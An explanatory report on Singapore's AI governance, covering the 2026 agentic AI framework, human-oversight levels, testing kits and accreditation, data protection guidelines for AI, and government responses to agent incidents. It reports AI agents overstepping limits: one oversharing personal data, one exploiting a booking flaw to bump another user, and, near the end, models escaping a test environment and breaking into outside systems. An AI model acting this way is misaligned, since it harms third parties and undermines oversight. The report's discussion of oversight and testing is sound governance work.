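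The IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four parts. A company should first assess and limit the risks. It considers what would make a failure more severe, such as access to sensitive data or irreversible actions, and what would make one more likely, such as greater autonomy or a more complex task. It then gives the agent only the tools and data it needs, and no more authority than the person it works for. The IMDA prefers limits built into the software to written instructions, because an agent can ignore an instruction but cannot use a tool the system blocks.

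The automation company Dayos did this for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether human review was realistic. The agent resolves the easiest 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For the next 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos's criteria leave out probability, which the 2020 harm matrix paired with severity, and include reversibility and the feasibility of human review, which the Model Framework listed only as additional factors.

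The second part makes people accountable. The company divides responsibility among its managers, developers, security staff and users, sets its suppliers' obligations by contract, and decides which actions need a person's approval.

The technical controls in the third part include testing how an agent carries out a task as well as the result, releasing agents gradually, and monitoring them after release. In one trial, Google and several Singapore government agencies had an agent fill in applications for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application did not need. In its logged reasoning, it sometimes classed the details as relevant and sometimes treated passing on all the information it had as a requirement. A test that checked only whether the agent completed the form would have missed the problem.

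The last part concerns users. People who deal with a company's agent should know that it is an agent, what it may do and whom to contact when it goes wrong. Employees who work with agents also need training, partly so they can still do the job when the agent fails. The IMDA suggests that companies might ask users to double-check all the information an agent provides. That is reasonable for an engineer with a coding assistant, but a customer often cannot check what a company's agent says about the company.

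### What changed in human oversight

The three degrees of oversight from 2020 have become four levels of human involvement. The IMDA does not say how the two sets correspond, but the nearest equivalents are fairly clear.

| Level in 2026 | What the person does | Nearest degree in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every action | In the loop |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can take over at any time | In the loop for some steps, over the loop for the rest |
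| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or steps in when the agent fails | In the loop for a few steps |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit the actions later | Out of the loop |

The new guidance keeps much of the earlier approach. A company still weighs the likelihood of harm against its severity, sets its own tolerance for risk and chooses how closely to supervise. Like the harm matrix, the new guidance has no thresholds.

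The main change is what the person oversees. The Model Framework generally asks for one degree of oversight for each type of decision, although Suade Labs had already used two in one product. An AI agent may take dozens of steps in a task, and the IMDA accepts that constantly supervising every step is impractical at scale. It asks companies to require human approval before particular actions, such as deleting data, sending a message or making a payment.

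The IMDA also no longer assumes that a person's approval means much by itself. It warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has usually been right, and recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take. Very few rejections or very fast approvals may mean that reviewers are approving actions without properly checking them. This addresses the weakness in the PDPC's 2018 paper, which took an employee's approval at face value. However, people who review a very good agent will also reject very little, so a company would have to recheck some approved actions to tell whether the reviews were careful.

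### Starter kits, accredited testers and chatbot cards

In January 2026 the IMDA also published its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which expands on the "testing and assurance" dimension of the generative AI framework and draws on a pilot with more than 30 companies. It covers five risks in applications built on language models: false answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks, and prompts designed to defeat an application's safeguards. A company using the kit identifies which risks apply and sets its thresholds, tests the application and then its components, and analyses the results.

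One method of testing for bias is the counterfactual test that the Model Framework suggested in 2020. The IMDA recommends ready-made benchmarks for some of the other risks, though several of the Singapore-specific ones were still in development when the kit came out. Like the PDPC in 2020, the IMDA sets no universal baseline. But it tells companies to set their thresholds before they test, which makes it harder to lower them after a poor result.

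A kit for testing agents followed on 14 October 2026, after several incidents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes one in which an agent, asked to book a gym class in Australia, exploited a flaw in the booking system to remove another person from the waiting list. Such an agent might look successful if judged only by its result. The IMDA's kit therefore has testers examine which tools the agent used, what information it accessed and whether it kept to its permissions.

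On the same day, the IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, announced the first five testing firms accredited by the AI Verify Foundation: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Companies in an earlier pilot had asked for such a scheme, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025). When Knovel tested an internal agent for the property company City Developments, its testers logged in as users with restricted access, then asked increasingly indirect questions about business areas those users were not supposed to see.

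AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that accreditation lasts a year and covers specific kinds of testing. It applies to the testing firm and does not certify the AI systems the firm examines. Resaro is a premier member of the foundation that accredited it, which raises a question of independence. That doesn't show that Resaro received favourable treatment, but an accreditor separate from the industry would avoid the question. Even so, the scheme goes well beyond Annex B of the Model Framework, which envisaged algorithm audits mainly at a regulator's request.

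For the public, the most visible new measure is the chatbot information card. The government's voluntary guidelines of July 2026, hosted by the IMDA, ask providers of public chatbots to explain in plain language what the chatbot can and cannot do, how it may handle users' data and how to report problems. Chng (2026) reports in *Singapore sets AI-specific privacy guidelines but avoids prescribed rules* that Google, Meta, the banks DBS and OCBC, Singapore Airlines and the health technology agency Synapxe promised to publish cards within six to twelve months. Teo compared the card to a medicine label, but medicine labels are compulsory, and a company with a poor chatbot can decline to publish a card.

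The PDPC's name no longer appears on most of this work. The IMDA leads on the agentic AI framework, the starter kits and the chatbot guidelines, while its foundation runs AI Verify, Moonshot and tester accreditation. The two share responsibility for the generative AI framework. The PDPC issued its own guidelines on generative AI in July 2026, but those concern personal data, where it has legal powers. The division between the IMDA and the PDPC is partly a matter of naming, since they are legally one body.

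### Influence abroad

The foreign guidance most clearly based on the Model Framework is the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued in February 2024. It is also voluntary, and its advice to organisations falls under the same four headings.

| Area | Model Framework (2020) | ASEAN Guide (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Two | Seven, including security, privacy and accountability |
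| Internal governance | Clear roles, training and risk management | Much the same |
| Human involvement | Three degrees of oversight, chosen by probability and severity of harm | The same three degrees, chosen according to risk |
| Operations | Guidance on data and measures for models | Similar guidance, in the order of a system's life cycle |
| Communication with stakeholders | Disclosure, explanations and channels for feedback | Much the same |
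| Advice to governments | None | National and regional recommendations |

Such similar headings and categories are good evidence of borrowing. ASEAN's later guide to generative AI also seems to follow Singapore. Testing and assurance is section 3.5 of the guide and the fifth of nine dimensions in Singapore's 2024 framework. However, Singapore is a member of ASEAN and leads its working group on AI governance, so the resemblance may reflect Singapore's part in the drafting as much as its neighbours' independent judgement. The resemblance also does not show how many companies in the region follow the advice.

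The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. That October, the IMDA and NIST completed a "crosswalk", a document that pairs AI Verify's checks with the corresponding parts of the NIST framework. It saves work for firms in both markets by showing where evidence gathered for one can also be used for the other. The AI Verify Foundation has a similar mapping to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

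These mappings document overlap, but they don't show that NIST or the standards body borrowed anything from Singapore. Singapore may have adapted some of its own work to theirs, since the IMDA presents its 2026 starter kit for language models as aligned with both.

MDDI called the agentic AI framework the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a review of academic work, Raji and Bashir (2026) also found no other formal framework devoted to agents. This supports Singapore's claim to have been early, but it does not show that others have followed the framework. Better evidence of that would be a foreign regulator that adopted its four levels of human involvement, or a foreign buyer that required an AI Verify report from its suppliers.

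## What data protection law requires of AI, and the dispute over voluntary rules

All the frameworks described so far are voluntary. But a company must comply with the PDPA when its AI system handles personal data, and the PDPC can fine it for violations.

The Act's usual consent requirement suits AI poorly. A company that wants to train a model on ten years of customer records can seldom ask every customer for new consent, and it may not have foreseen this use when it collected the records. Parliament made such uses easier when it amended the Act in November 2020, and the PDPC has since issued two sets of guidelines on how the amended Act applies to AI.

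### What the 2020 amendments changed

The amendments added three ways to use personal data without asking each person for express consent, and relaxed an existing exception for research.

| Legal route | Where it fits an AI project | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Any reasonable purpose | People know the purpose and agree to it |
| Deemed consent by notification (new in 2020) | A new use of customers' data | The company judges that the use is unlikely to harm people, and gives them time to opt out |
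| Business improvement (new in 2020) | Improving or developing the company's own products and operations | Data that identifies nobody would not do, and a reasonable person would find the use appropriate |
| Legitimate interests (new in 2020) | Detecting fraud, for example | The benefit outweighs any harm to the individual, and the company discloses that it relies on this exception |
| Research | Research with no particular product in view | There is a clear public benefit, and the company does not use the results to make decisions about the individual |
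| Publicly available data | Copying open web pages | A reasonable person would find the use appropriate |

Parliament also raised the maximum fine, which had been S$1 million. Since October 2022, the PDPC has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore if that turnover exceeds S$10 million.

The amendments put into law much of the move from consent to accountability that Yaacob had called for in 2017. Companies can use data more freely, but they must do their own assessments of the possible harm, which customers rarely see, and answer to the PDPC if those assessments are wrong.

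### The 2024 guidelines on recommendations and decisions

In March 2024 the PDPC explained how these routes apply to AI systems that make recommendations or decisions, such as a bank's credit model. According to Data Protection Report, a company can rely on the business improvement exception to build or improve a product, personalise its services, or make its own decisions more efficient. It can share data for this purpose only within its corporate group, while the research exception allows sharing with other companies.

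A company also needs a legal basis, usually consent, for the personal data its system takes in after release. The PDPC encourages companies to tell people what the product does, what types of data it uses, why the data is relevant, and which features of the data are more likely to influence the result. A borrower who knew those features would have something close to an explanation of the decision, but a company that leaves them out does not automatically break the law.

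### The July 2026 guidelines on generative AI

The 2024 guidelines did not cover generative AI. The PDPC consulted on draft guidelines on generative AI in June 2026 and issued its *Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* on 20 July.

Developers of generative models collect much of their training data by scraping, which is the use of programs to copy web pages in bulk. The PDPC accepts that developers may scrape personal data without consent from pages that anyone can open. The use must still pass the Act's test of reasonableness. *Brief on Proposed Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data*, from the Indian industry body DSCI, notes this requirement in its discussion of the June draft.

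A "digital barrier", such as a paywall, a login or a tool that blocks bots, does not by itself make data non-public, as Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's PDPC issues new advisory guidance on use of personal data* (2026) explains. The developer has to consider the barrier's purpose and effect, how hard it is to get past, and whether the same data is freely available elsewhere. By these criteria, a news site that admits anyone who pays looks fairly public, while a forum that admits only approved members does not. GDPRLocal's *Singapore AI Training Data Guidelines* is therefore wrong to tell companies that they can use the exception only where there was no barrier.

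A developer that scrapes data when the point is arguable must put its reasoning in writing and produce it if the PDPC asks, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026). The PDPC also advises people who do not want their data scraped to put up barriers, but people cannot do this when their names and photographs appear on someone else's site.

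Companies also train models on what the PDPC calls "User Data", data that customers provide or generate by using a service. If a company relies on consent to use this data for large-scale training or fine-tuning, it must give an AI-specific notice. The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that a general reference to "new product development" is no longer enough. The notice must make clear what data the company will use, how it will train the model and what the model is for, and the PDPC encourages companies to explain how to decline or withdraw consent. A company may not refuse to serve customers who decline, unless the service reasonably requires this use of their data.

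People keep their right to see and correct their data after a company has trained a model on it. This is difficult in practice because a model has no file on each person that an engineer could edit. If a chatbot looks up facts in a separate database, the company can correct the entry there. For the model itself, the PDPC expects the company to take reasonable steps, such as removing the data before the next training run and filtering the model's output in the meantime. A person the model makes false statements about may therefore have to rely on a filter for some time.

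The guidelines divide responsibility among three kinds of organisation. For example, a clinic might buy a booking chatbot from a software firm that built it on another company's language model.

- **The clinic is the system deployer.** It bears the main responsibility for complying with the PDPA, including protecting patients' data and limiting what the chatbot collects.
- **The software firm is the system provider.** When it handles patients' messages for the clinic, it is a "data intermediary" with narrower duties, mainly to keep the data secure. When it builds a system with its own datasets, it has all the duties of an organisation under the Act.
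- **The language model's developer is the model provider.** It has full duties for the data it uses to develop models, including any it collects from the clinic's chatbot. If it keeps training data for future models, the PDPC encourages it to publish a policy that explains why.

So the clinic has the main responsibility but probably knows the least about the model. Rajah & Tann's *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development* reports that a deployer must get enough information about its suppliers' safeguards before it buys. The PDPC mostly encourages rather than requires suppliers to share that information, and a small clinic has little power to make them do so.

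### A worked case: customers' voice recordings

Suppose a telephone company wants to train a speech model on recordings of its customer service calls. The recordings are User Data and are not public. The company should first ask whether it needs consent.

If a company uses recorded calls to train a model that will help its own call centre understand callers better, the business improvement exception may apply. The company would have to show that it could not reasonably use anonymised recordings, and that a reasonable person would find the use appropriate. If it meets both conditions, it needs neither consent nor an AI-specific notification. The exception also covers new products, but appropriateness becomes harder to show if the company plans to sell a model that generates speech, because someone who called about a bill is unlikely to expect their voice to be used to build one.

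The company could instead try deemed consent by notification. It would have to judge that the training was unlikely to harm customers, tell them about it and give them a reasonable time to opt out.

If neither route works, the company needs actual consent. Callers have probably heard a message that the company may record calls "for quality and training purposes", but most would take this to mean training staff, so the company needs a new notice. The notice might say that the company will use recordings and transcripts of service calls to train a model that recognises speech, and that customers can refuse in their account settings. The company must keep serving those who refuse.

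A supplier that trains the model only on the company's behalf is a data intermediary. If the supplier also keeps the recordings to improve its own products, it takes on the full duties of an organisation and needs its own legal basis.

As the case shows, Xinhua's *Singapore requires consent for reuse of user data in GenAI development* (2026) overstates the requirement in its headline. Companies need consent only where no exception applies, and they need the AI-specific notification only where they rely on consent. The guidelines create no new legal duty, because they are the PDPC's advisory reading of an Act that already binds companies. They still carry more weight than the Model Framework. Rajah & Tann expect them to play a key role when the PDPC decides whether a company has broken the law.

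### Anonymised and shared data

A company can avoid most of these questions if it anonymises the data, since the PDPA does not cover anonymised data. Deleting names is rarely enough, because a postcode, a birth date and a job title may together point to one person. The PDPC does not treat data as anonymised if there is a serious possibility that someone could re-identify the individual. Its *Guide to Basic Anonymisation* (2022) explains how to remove direct identifiers, alter other details, measure the risk of re-identification and manage the remaining risk. One measure is k-anonymity. If k is five, every record shares its identifying details with at least four others. Since the 2020 amendments, it has been a crime to re-identify anonymised data without authorisation.

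Voice recordings are hard to anonymise because a friend may still recognise the voice after the telephone company cuts out names and account numbers. Distorting the voice enough to prevent this may also remove information needed to train the model.

Privacy-enhancing technologies let companies analyse data without exposing it. In federated learning, for example, each company trains a model on its own computers and shares only the resulting updates. In 2022 the IMDA and the PDPC opened a sandbox where companies can try such tools with support from technical suppliers, some funding and compliance advice. Mastercard used it to test whether institutions in different countries could exchange information on financial crime while the data stayed encrypted.

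The Trusted Data Sharing Framework, which the two bodies published in June 2019, helps companies with the more ordinary work of agreeing on the purpose, legal basis, contract terms and technical safeguards for sharing data. It is voluntary and does not allow any sharing that the PDPA forbids.

### The government's case against one AI law

Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for digital policy, said in 2024 that there were no immediate plans for an overarching AI law, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Singapore's twin engine approach to AI regulation*. Her ministry, MDDI (2026), gave the fullest recent statement of the government's reasons on 7 July, in a written reply to Alex Yeo, a member of parliament. Yeo had asked what would make a high-risk use of AI warrant regulation, and whether the ministry would require human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people.

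The ministry replied that the need for regulation depends on how people use a technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. Many existing laws apply whether or not someone uses AI. For example, an employer that screens applicants with AI will have to comply with the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act, and the police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act against AI-enabled scams. Where the law falls short, the government prefers targeted measures, such as the ban on deceptive digital depictions of election candidates. In some sectors, regulators issue guidelines first and use what they learn to develop later policy.

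This is a good argument against a single statute for every use of AI. A law that defined AI in 2019 would have been written with recommendation engines in mind, and might have fitted chatbots and agents badly. But the argument depends on the government noticing when existing law falls short. In May 2026 Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the agentic AI framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) replied that it would monitor practice and adjust the framework, but specified no trigger. The July reply listed factors without thresholds and left open whether human oversight would become compulsory. When Cai Yinzhou asked in August about mandatory requirements for high-consequence uses, MDDI (2026) referred him to the July reply. These answers leave unclear when companies should expect regulation and what evidence critics would need to persuade the government.

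### What critics object to

Much of the scholarly criticism concerns voluntary AI ethics in general, but it applies to Singapore's frameworks too. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), Thilo Hagendorff compared 22 sets of guidelines and objected that breaking them usually has no consequences. Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, argued in *From Ethics to Law* (2023) that the many guides had produced broad agreement on principles, but that far less work had gone into how to implement them.

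The government can reply that the underlying laws carry penalties. A company that follows no framework and leaks its customers' data still faces a fine under the PDPA. This reply is convincing where a statute covers the harm. The Workplace Fairness Act will help a job applicant whom a biased model rejects, but not a borrower whom a biased model turns down for a loan.

Individuals also have limited means of redress. *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) contrasts AI development with medicine, where patients can hold doctors to account through professional bodies and the courts. The PDPA lets people sue if a breach of certain duties directly causes them loss. In *Reed v Bellingham* (2022), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that such loss includes emotional distress, but not loss of control over personal data alone. The Act gives people no general right to have a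 person review an automated decision, so someone wrongly refused a loan by a model may have no breach to sue over.

Two reports from the Singapore Academy of Law's law reform committee examine what happens when AI causes physical harm. The first, on autonomous car accidents (2020), compares negligence, product liability and no-fault compensation. Negligence is difficult to apply because the victim has to show who was careless, and possible defendants include the carmaker, the software supplier and the owner. The second, on criminal liability (2021), identifies the hardest cases as those where nobody intended the harm. It considers new offences and duties modelled on workplace safety law.

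The best reply is that courts can adapt existing law. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied ordinary contract law to trades between computer programs by asking what the programmer had known. But those programs followed fixed rules, and the method is harder to apply to a model whose developers did not write its rules and cannot fully explain them.

Graham Greenleaf, a scholar of Asian privacy law, criticised the PDPA's many exemptions as early as 2012, in *Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act 2012*. The exemption for public agencies matters more now that they use AI. In 2019, the government defended this exemption by citing its internal rules. Those rules may protect data as well as the PDPA does, but citizens cannot complain to the PDPC about a ministry's AI system.

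Data protection law does little about harms that involve no personal data. Nathalie Smuha argues in *Beyond the Individual* (2021) that AI can damage society as a whole, for instance by undermining democratic debate, even when no single person can show an injury. Singapore has begun to fill such gaps one at a time. Legal 500 reports that 2025 amendments to the criminal law cover AI-generated child abuse material even when no real child was involved. Targeted laws like this can be precise and quick to pass, but they work less well for a harm that nobody has anticipated and that is over before Parliament can act.

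### Ministers' response to the AI agent incidents

Several such harms came to light in 2026. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the software-sharing site Hugging Face. Meta and Anthropic then reported that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An OpenAI agent had also broken into an Australian government health system in June. OpenAI discovered this in August but did not tell the authorities until weeks later.

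Teo wrote on 17 September that safe air travel depends on thousands of standards and regulations, and that "in time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI". This went further than her ministry's earlier replies, because many aviation rules are compulsory. But the Singaporean measures she cited were AI Verify, the national AI Safety Institute and the model frameworks, none of which obliges a company to do anything. Five days later, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong wrote that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). In July, his government had declined to say whether it would require such oversight, even for important automated decisions.

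Singapore has asked for more abroad than at home. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution. There is a case for starting with international rules, since a small country has little control over models that foreign companies develop, but Singapore could still regulate how companies use those models within its borders.

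Parliament discussed the Australian incident on 6 and 7 October. Teo said no Singaporean agency had received a report of a cyber-attack on its systems by an unsupervised AI agent, and that the government was still studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI. Tan Kiat How, the former PDPC commissioner and now a senior minister of state, called the risks of agents "extensions of existing challenges". The ministry had used the same phrase in a reply a year earlier, before any of these incidents (MDDI, 2025).

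Another member, Alex Yam, asked whether AI developers had to notify the authorities promptly of such incidents. AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026) reports that Tan welcomed companies that take responsibility, but said Singapore could not simply wait for others to report that they were hacking it. He said the government would keep reviewing its rules on incident reporting. Tan is right that Singapore cannot rely on such reports, because a criminal using a public model will not make one. But this does not answer the case Yam raised, in which an identifiable company knew about a breach for weeks. The PDPA's duty to report data breaches would not fill this gap, because it applies to the organisation that holds the data and exempts public agencies.

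Tan also mentioned a more ordinary failure, in which an employee of the food company Bee Cheng Hiang used an AI-generated script to send emails and exposed the addresses of more than 95,000 customers. The PDPA already covers how private companies handle customer data, so the government's reliance on existing law makes sense in this case.

The central bank issued its non-binding guidelines on AI risk the same day. Under them, financial institutions are accountable for risks from other companies' AI. The bank will consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents (Benicia Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, The Business Times, 2026).

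By early November, ministers had not proposed a general AI law or binding rules for agents. On 4 November the member of parliament Tin Pei Ling suggested a registry where anyone could check an agent's identity and what it is authorised to do. Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, replied that the government would work with industry, build on emerging standards and then assess whether a national registry was needed, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026). The government's technology agency is already building an internal registry that records which official is responsible for each public-sector AI agent.
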